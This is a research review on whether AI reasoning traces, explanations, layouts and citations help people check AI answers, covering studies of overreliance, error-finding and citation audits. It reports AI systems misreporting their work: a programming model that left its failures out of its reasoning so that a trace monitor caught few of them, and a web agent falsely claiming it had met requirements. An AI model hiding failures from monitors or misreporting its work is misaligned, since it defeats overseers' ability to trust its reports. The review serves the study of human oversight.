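$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\frac{1}{n}(p_{i1} + \cdots + p_{in})},$$

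where $L_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens.

Suppose a model writes four traces about whether it will rain tomorrow, and one of them leads to the one-token answer "no". If "no" has a probability of 0.8 after that trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If "no" were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading that trace would not help predict the answer.

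On its own, this reward could encourage the model to turn ordinary phrases into a private code for its answers. The team therefore penalises the model if its outputs after a given trace differ too much from the original model's. The reward is also the same for the most informative quarter of each question's traces, so training concentrates on the others.

In one experiment, the team first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made them less informative, and then applied the new method. A model judge gave each trace two grades from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning behind the output and one for whether a person could understand it. The scores below are geometric means of the two grades.

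| Test | Original score | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The team trained only on GPQA questions in both stages, which may be why the method recovered less on the other two tests. Still, the results suggest that a trace can regain some of the missing reasoning without returning to its original length.

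In another experiment, a small programming model had learned to leave its failures out of its trace. A monitor that read only the trace caught 1.4% of the programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. After the new training it caught 37.4%, and it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other programs, up from 2.9%. When the team instead rewarded the model for writing more, the traces grew to about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the failures. The method also improved traces that nobody had deliberately made worse. According to the team, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict and gave the reasoning more influence on the final answer.

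A person checking an answer would benefit less directly. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a trace that leads clearly to a mistake can score as well as one that leads to a correct answer. Such a trace could still help a reader find the mistake, because it is more likely to include the reasoning that produced it. But the monitor in the programming experiment still missed more than 60% of the failures. The team also repaired the traces only of models that were still writing them, so the results do not show that the method would work on a model that solves a problem without writing a trace. Users of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models would see the improvement only if it carried over into the summary or the written solution.

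## Whether readers judge answers better when they see the reasoning

Seeing a model's reasoning tends to make people trust the model more and agree with it more often. It is less clear whether seeing the reasoning helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to see an AI's answers either alone or with some form of reasoning, and making sure that the AI is sometimes wrong.

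These experiments measure different things, so their results are hard to compare directly. In some, people judge whether the AI's answer is right. In others, researchers score the answers people give after consulting the AI, or count how often people end up agreeing with it. More agreement is overreliance only when the AI is wrong.

### Earlier studies of model-written explanations

Before reasoning models became common, researchers tested explanations that language models wrote for their answers. Si and colleagues summed up the difficulty in the title of a 2024 paper: *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. They also tested a contrastive method, which shows readers arguments on both sides.

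In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct, but that sources and inconsistencies made people rely less on incorrect answers (recounted in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). Steyvers and colleagues found that people who saw a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. None of these studies tested the long traces that reasoning models write.

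### Exam answers that readers could not easily check

Palod and colleagues did test such traces. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had to judge the answer largely from what they were shown. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

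The team assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer plus R1's raw trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Errors among accepted answers |
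|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are called "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that they led people to accept more answers whether or not these were correct. That is true of the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not of the raw traces. People who saw the traces accepted far more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, and tied for the most correct verdicts. The traces were therefore informative under the earlier distinction between persuading and informing.

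According to the abstract, only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw summaries also accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

The team still has reason to worry about reasoning traces. Readers who saw a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it did not visibly protect them from overreliance. It helped only by making them less suspicious of correct answers.

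The groups were too small to show whether the trace changed how often readers accepted wrong answers. The paper's appendix compares each condition with the two-sided arguments but does not compare the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating every verdict as independent, gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 percentage points for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers. For wrong answers, the interval runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, so the trace could have considerably increased overreliance, or reduced it, without the experiment detecting the change.

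Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their verdicts were less often correct when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%).

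A confusing trace may have been a useful warning. The published rates imply that about 56% of the answers whose traces participants rated unhelpful were wrong, compared with about 45% of those whose traces they rated helpful. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

### Arguments for and against an answer

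Palod and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V3, write the two-sided arguments. They gave it the problem and R1's answer, and asked for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. They did not tell it whether the answer was correct.

One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer was a short derivation. The argument against it was a list of possible errors, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate integral, which would have led to option B. The list included no actual mistake, since there was none. A reader who knows calculus could use it to decide what to check, but one who doesn't might just become more doubtful.

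Participants who saw the arguments on both sides made somewhat better choices than those who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of all answers, so the arguments did not simply make people more doubtful.

It is uncertain how much the two-sided arguments improve readers' verdicts. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, participants who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of a correct verdict than those who saw the two-sided arguments (*p* = 0.032). But the simple difference in correct verdicts was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Participants who saw the two-sided arguments also gave no more correct verdicts than those who saw the raw trace. They accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.0% for those who saw the trace, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.139).

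The evidence that giving only one side does harm is a little stronger. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the argument in favour had odds of accepting its answer 1.73 times those of people who saw both sides (*p* = 0.017). Users can get something similar to both sides by asking a model to argue against its own answer. The result is a reason to do so, but the study is too small to show how much it would help.

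### Solving logic problems with a chatbot

People often use a chatbot to help produce their own answer instead of just judging the chatbot's. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the law-school admission test. In one problem, participants had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. They did not know that the chatbot was right on only five of the ten problems.

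One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer. A third group saw the full trace first and could see the answer only by pressing a button.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
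| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries and full traces of the reasoning both increased trust, but neither improved scores. Summaries made almost no difference to the number of problems people solved out of ten, and probably didn't raise it by more than about a quarter of a problem. People who saw full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than those who saw only answers, which put them closer to the 5 they would have scored by copying the chatbot every time.

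People who saw full traces also overestimated their scores by more than people who saw only the answers. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates, 7.91 and 7.92 respectively, but the group that saw full traces actually scored lower.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people found the interaction more interesting when they saw reasoning, and took their interest as a sign that they were doing well. They found that people who rated the experience as more exciting or novel also overestimated their scores more. But participants gave both ratings in the same session, and some may have been more positive about everything, so the correlation does not show that enjoyment caused the overestimate.

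Another weakness in the result for full traces is that they came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, while the answers and summaries came from GPT-5, whose raw traces OpenAI does not release. The team chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but gpt-oss-20b may still have written less clearly or answered follow-up questions less well. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm from full traces is, if anything, understated. They may be right about the button, but the change of model could still have affected the result.

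Participants could also earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly, but not for solving the problems, which may have made them less motivated to check the chatbot's work. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both used GPT-5.

The participants' own descriptions suggest that few used the trace to check the answer. In the full-trace group, about 35% relied on the chatbot mainly to get the answer, and 31% let the chatbot guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down". In the summary group, 29% compared the reasoning with their own and 28% relied on the chatbot for the answer.

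### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A person who knows a relevant fact that an AI lacks may have good reason to overrule it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning makes people less willing to do so. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates.

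For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. A formula determined the right decision, with weights of 1.5 for personality, 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The researchers chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who had only two ratings, but less accurate than people who had all three.

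Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one paragraph of it, and some saw three different arguments for the recommendation.

| Result | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
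| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In every group, participants agreed with the AI less often and made better decisions once they had the personality rating. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often than those who did not, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.001). Brief reasoning increased agreement about as much as extensive reasoning.

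The drop in the accuracy gain from 18.2 to 15.0 points is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect better early decisions rather than people later failing to use what they knew. Chen and colleagues calculated the gain by subtracting each group's accuracy on the first 20 candidates from its accuracy on the second 20. They report that showing reasoning modestly improved decisions on the first 20, because the AI was more accurate than people at that stage. A group that starts out more accurate gains less, even if it finishes at the same level.

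Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original reasoning, but the team prompted a model to shorten it, so readers did not see a raw trace either. For the extensive version, the team asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the model were still thinking. For the brief version, the team required a clear decision and ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide".

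This rewriting probably removed hesitation that could have warned readers. The team's published example prompt included two past candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, one hired and the other rejected. A raw trace might well have included this contradiction and the conclusion that something else must matter. In the published example of the rewritten reasoning, the model rejects the applicant, citing a rejected candidate with better education and giving two more arguments for the same decision.

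The experiment is therefore better evidence about polished justifications than about traces. It is still relevant to users of commercial models, because they usually see a rewritten summary of the trace.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts earlier research that found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. Everyone in this experiment had to decide first, yet showing them the reasoning still increased agreement. Fernandes and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which the interface prompts people to describe their own reasoning before showing them the model's, but they did not test it.

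### Confident wording

Models often write as if they were weighing evidence and changing their minds. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such language leads people to see a model as a capable thinker, which makes them more willing to let it decide for them. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers. Their paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment.

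In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone. They showed each of 800 people one case: a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasons. Some explanations were sound. In others, the team had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Separately, they varied the tone by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps", or "clear" and "definitely".

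When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound explanations. People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the cautiously worded explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their stated trust in the model hardly changed, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

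These rates probably include sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm, because they are lower than they would be for flawed explanations alone. Confident wording may therefore make people less inclined to object to anything, as well as worse at spotting real mistakes. Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, but participants may have thought some of these steps were too obvious to mention. Moral judgements also often have no agreed right answer.

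Missing steps were the most frequent fault in explanations that the team collected from six models. A reader looking for mistakes in the text can easily overlook a step that isn't there, so it helps to ask separately what the argument assumes.

### Experts looking at medical scans

Most participants in these studies were not experts in the task, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4: either a suggested diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

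The radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without help, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (*p* = 0.040). This is the most favourable result for showing reasoning in any of these experiments.

But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its steps. It got 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference of one case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The radiologists may have benefited mainly from better advice rather than from reading the AI's reasons.

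Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. The step-by-step group still did better in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (*p* = 0.016). But the explanations had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The researchers note that this analysis excludes cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

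The figures for wrong diagnoses do not clearly support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. So offering alternatives does not automatically make people more critical, although two-sided arguments seemed to help in the exam experiment.

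These explanations were also solutions of about 190 words that GPT-4 wrote in response to a prompt. They were much shorter and tidier than most raw traces from reasoning models.

Other work with physicians has had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. The paper also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not prevent this.

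*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a reasoning model with an AI that also used tools. Physicians sometimes trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones from both systems, but made significantly fewer such mistakes with the tool-using AI. They seem to have paid attention to that AI's reasoning. In 50 cases they rejected the reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of those cases they did not choose the AI's final output as the one they would most rely on. Since the two systems differed in more than the reasoning they displayed, the comparison does not show what the reasoning contributed.

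### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was wrong. If seeing reasoning makes people follow an AI more, their results will improve when it is better than they are and get worse when it isn't. In the hiring experiment, agreeing more with the AI helped people a little at first, but hurt them once they knew more than it did. GPT-4 was right on at least 15 of the radiologists' 20 cases when it suggested a single diagnosis, so following it was usually a good idea, but the chatbot in the logic experiment was right only half the time.

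The same applies to the exam answers. Suppose the share of right answers that people accept, and the share of wrong ones, stayed the same however accurate the AI was. If the AI were right 90% of the time, readers of the raw trace would judge about 72% of answers correctly, and readers of the two-sided arguments about 66%. If it were right 10% of the time, the figures would be about 49% and 55%. The two groups would do equally well if the AI were right about half the time, the rate that Palod and colleagues chose. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be reliable, so these figures are only a guide.

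By this measure, what is best to show people depends on how reliable the AI is on the question, which they often don't know. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors than about the total number of correct verdicts has less reason to prefer the trace. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, about 7% of the answers each group accepted would be wrong.

The reader's skill matters too, but the evidence does not show a simple pattern. In the exam experiment, participants who said they couldn't solve a problem gave correct verdicts 58.9% of the time with the raw trace and 46.7% of the time with only the answer. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were correct more often without the trace (80.0%) than with it (63.6%). They had already written down their own answer, so a long trace may have distracted them or led them to abandon it. These subgroups are small, and the participants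 rated their own knowledge.

Experts can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows how strongly a recommendation alone, without a reasoning trace, can influence an expert.

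Whether readers could check the answer probably matters most. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, described earlier, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard problem much easier to check. The high-school graduates could rarely check an answer to an exam problem, with or without a trace. The logic problems could not be checked quickly either, since a person had to judge which argument was better. The radiologists could compare each claim about a scan with the scan itself, but their results do not show that the explanations helped them catch mistakes.

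No experiment described here used reasoning traces and directly varied how easily readers could confirm the answer. Fernandes and colleagues suggest giving people similar problems with and without a quick way to confirm the answer, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that tests code. Layout could also matter, since readers may fail to check a step that is hard to find in a long trace. Lim and colleagues, among others, have studied whether a different arrangement helps.

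## How the layout of reasoning affects error-finding

Some researchers show every participant the reasoning and vary only its layout, such as plain text, a graph or a list of sub-questions. They usually plant mistakes in otherwise correct solutions so that they know exactly where the mistakes are. Layout can greatly affect whether people find the faulty step in a short solution. There is much less evidence that it helps people notice that a long piece of work has gone wrong.

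### Text, code and graphs

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to grade-school word problems, each four to seven steps long. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. They had no time limit.

Each student saw one of four formats. The first was ordinary step-by-step text. The second showed one step at a time and highlighted each quantity in its own colour. The third presented each step as a line of simplified program code. The fourth was a graph with the quantities in boxes, linked by the calculations between them.

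| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The planted errors were of nine types, including a miscalculation, a wrong number taken from the question, a missing step and a faulty unit conversion. Each student saw ten solutions, one for each error type and one that was correct. A student who marked all ten wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. A layout that only made students more suspicious would also have raised the share of correct verdicts. With about 31 correct solutions per format, the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

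The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a student cannot tell which step is wrong from suspicion alone. Students were significantly better at finding it with all three interactive formats than with plain text. However, the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts, so the study does not show that a graph is better than highlighted text.

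The evidence that the graph saved time is weak, since no format was significantly faster than any other in direct comparisons. The paper also reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for verdicts, finding the faulty step and time. Three different measures would hardly ever produce identical results, so some of these figures are probably copying errors.

The formats differed in more than layout, because only the interactive ones had a short summary of the problem's key quantities next to the solution. A student can use this summary to quickly spot a step that uses the wrong number. The summary may explain much of the benefit, and adding it to the plain-text format would be a simple way to test this.

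Highlighting can also make people less critical. *HoT* (2025) tested traces that highlight facts from the question and the places where the reasoning uses them. People had up to two minutes to judge each answer. Those who saw highlights took nearly 25% less time than those who saw the same kind of trace without them. They recognised more of the right answers (84.5% instead of 78.8%) but fewer of the wrong ones (only 54.8%).

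### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues compared six reasoning formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, averaging 3.8 steps, for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. In the error-finding task, each participant read all six versions of one problem, some of which contained a planted error. The error was either a miscalculation or a statement that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

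| Format | Voted most helpful | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Sub-questions solved in turn | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Several chains and a vote | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then its execution | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
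| General template filled in | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

(Another five participants saw no difference in helpfulness.)

In every format, participants suspected an error in more than 90% of the faulty versions. The formats differed mainly in whether participants could locate the error. The table's figures for locating errors leave out participants who suspected an error but did not name a step.

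The difference between plain steps and the plan format in finding the faulty step is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent gives *p* ≈ 0.004. For false alarms, where the two formats differ by only three responses, it gives *p* ≈ 0.4.

The gap may still be weak evidence about plans in general, because the faulty plan-format solutions came from only six problems. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in these solutions chose the right description of the error. One or two confusing examples could have lowered the result considerably. GPT-5 also wrote each format from a different prompt, so length and wording varied along with structure. The format that solves sub-questions in turn is also highly structured, yet people found the faulty step in it about as often as in plain steps.

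### Why preference is a poor guide

The plan format received the most votes for overall helpfulness, but only two more than plain steps, even though the two formats differed widely in how often people found the faulty step. When asked which format best helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 people chose sub-questions and 6 chose plain steps, although sub-questions had the highest rate of false alarms.

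Readers know how easy a text was to follow, but they usually don't find out which mistakes they missed. A plan can make a solution look methodical even if the calculations below it are wrong. Participants said they would be slightly less likely to verify reasoning before using it if it was in the plan format than in any other. People may like a layout partly because it makes checking seem unnecessary.

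People can perform best with the layout they prefer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the graph had both the highest satisfaction ratings and the best results. But confirming this requires a test with known errors, and evaluations of new tools often rely on ratings. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that people found structured steps more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. *HANSEL* (2026) reports that the average rating for ease of verification rose from 2.43 to 4.43 with a tool that highlights the evidence behind a web agent's answer.

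### When the reasoning appears, and how certain it sounds

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied when people saw a model's reasoning. Each of the 68 online participants asked the model six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The group that saw the reasoning together with the answer accepted 89% of the answers, the group that saw it after a short delay accepted 95%, and the group that had to press a button to reveal it accepted 88%. The differences were not significant, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

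The researchers also planted a flaw in half of the explanations and ended some with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the explanation ended with confidence, 91% when it had no such sentence and 84% when it ended with doubt. Trust in the information followed the same pattern.

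The researchers added these sentences to both valid and flawed reasoning, so the model's tone did not indicate the reasoning's quality. Tone still changed the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for an actual flaw.

Accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not necessarily overreliance, because the answer could still be correct. In the published example, the flawed explanation says that Miami is in California, but its conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast is correct. A participant who noticed the mistake and rejected the answer would have been wrong. The experiment shows that people react to flaws and tone, but not that they can catch wrong answers.

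### Long traces and natural errors

Planting errors lets researchers score participants against known answers, but planted errors are easier to find than many natural ones. A solution usually has only one, it sits in a single step, and participants know to look for it. A real trace can run to thousands of words, and its weaknesses may be spread over many steps.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe such a trace from DeepSeek-R1 in *When the Chain Breaks*. The model was asked how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season had batted. It recalled some statistics and said it wasn't sure of them, but later repeated them as established facts without having found new evidence. It also collected facts about another player, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison.

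The team built ReasonDiag, a tool for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. It maps which steps depend on which, checks factual claims by web search and tests inferences with a logic program. It then marks in red the suspect steps and the conclusions that depend on them. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a trace's overall strategy from its detailed execution so that readers can open only the parts they need.

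Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study did not measure whether these users found more errors than readers of plain text. The tool also flags many sound steps. If it misjudges an early step, it may also flag later steps that depend on it, and this pattern accounted for 44% of its false alarms. Users found it easier to locate a flagged step than to work out why it was wrong.

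### Agents' work logs

AI agents that write code or use websites produce even longer records, which combine reasoning with actions and their results. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Many needed an hour or two to make sense of a run. In interviews for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers described spot-checking records and seldom reading them in full.

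A clearer layout can help people who already know what to look for. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten records of a programming agent's work. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. People answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds with a diagram of the agent's steps, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the ordinary text log. They did not have to judge whether the finished work was right, which is harder when nothing has visibly failed.

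Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested that harder task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used records from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user, and kept the agent's own mistakes instead of planting any. In one study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 with a short text linked to evidence, and 15 with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

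People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by drawing attention to the sequence of actions and away from how well the agent had carried out each one. But the three summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The list also took longest to use.

The team then added the list to the full record, linked each requirement to the relevant evidence, and compared this version with the original interface. Another 12 people judged four answers with each. Their accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new version. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers.

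With the new interface, people took about 230 seconds instead of 271 when they caught an error. When they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong verdict (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The study was small and gave no sign that the new interface helped people catch more errors.

One reason may be that the researchers based the list on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface marked that requirement with a green tick. Participants could check individual facts against the linked pages, but several said they could not tell whether the agent had missed a better source.

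## Citations and the checking of sources

A reader can check a statement against its cited source without following the model's reasoning. This works only if the page exists and supports the statement, and the reader opens it. In recent audits, most links worked, but the pages often did not support the statements. In the best experiment on the subject, most readers never opened a link.

### How a system attaches a source

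Suppose someone asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A system that checks its sources might go through six steps:

1. It searches the web and finds a factbook page on Brazil and a page on the population of South America.
2. It reads both pages and notes that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million.
3. It drafts the sentence "Brazil is the continent's largest country and has about 48% of its people" and cites the factbook page.
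4. It splits the sentence into two claims, one about Brazil's size and one about its share of the population.
5. It compares each claim with the cited page. The page supports the claim about size. It gives Brazil's population but not the continent's, so it does not support the claim about the share.
6. It revises the draft by citing the second page as well. If it had found no such page, it could have removed the claim.

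The factbook page is real, accurate and on the right topic, so a reader who only glances at the link is unlikely to notice the problem in step 5. Some systems skip the last three steps, and auditors then carry out steps 4 and 5 on the finished answers.

Research agents, which search at length and write long cited reports, often divide this work among several models. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four mistakes that can occur when one model passes material to the next. In the Brazil example, the orchestrator might write 58%, a figure that isn't in its notes. It might take the continent's population from a note that has no source. It might copy the 48% correctly but drop the citations, or cite only one of the two pages needed to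 support it. In the last three cases, the statement may still be true, but the reader cannot confirm it from the citations.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The first commercial search engines to write cited answers worked like earlier research systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), in which a language model answers from text retrieved for the question. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four of these engines and defined two measures that later audits have adapted.

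Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It covers every statement about the outside world, however obvious. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that support their whole statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ counts citations that support part of a statement, provided that the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

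The table applies these rules to a four-sentence answer about Brazil.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil has about 213 million people. | Factbook | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| South America has about 440 million. | None | No | 0 of 0 |
| Brazil therefore has about 48% of the continent's people. | Factbook, continent page | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
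| Its share has fallen since 2000. | Factbook | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. If the third sentence cited only the factbook, recall would fall to 25% and precision to 33%. The second sentence matches the page on the continent, but it lowers recall because the answer cites no source for it.

Liu and colleagues had 34 people apply these measures to answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, using 1,450 questions per engine. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. Answers that people rated more helpful tended to have lower precision (correlation −0.96). A correlation that strong probably comes from comparing the four engines' averages, so it may rest on only four data points. The team attributes this pattern to some engines copying sentences from web pages, which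 made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

### What the audits of 2026 found

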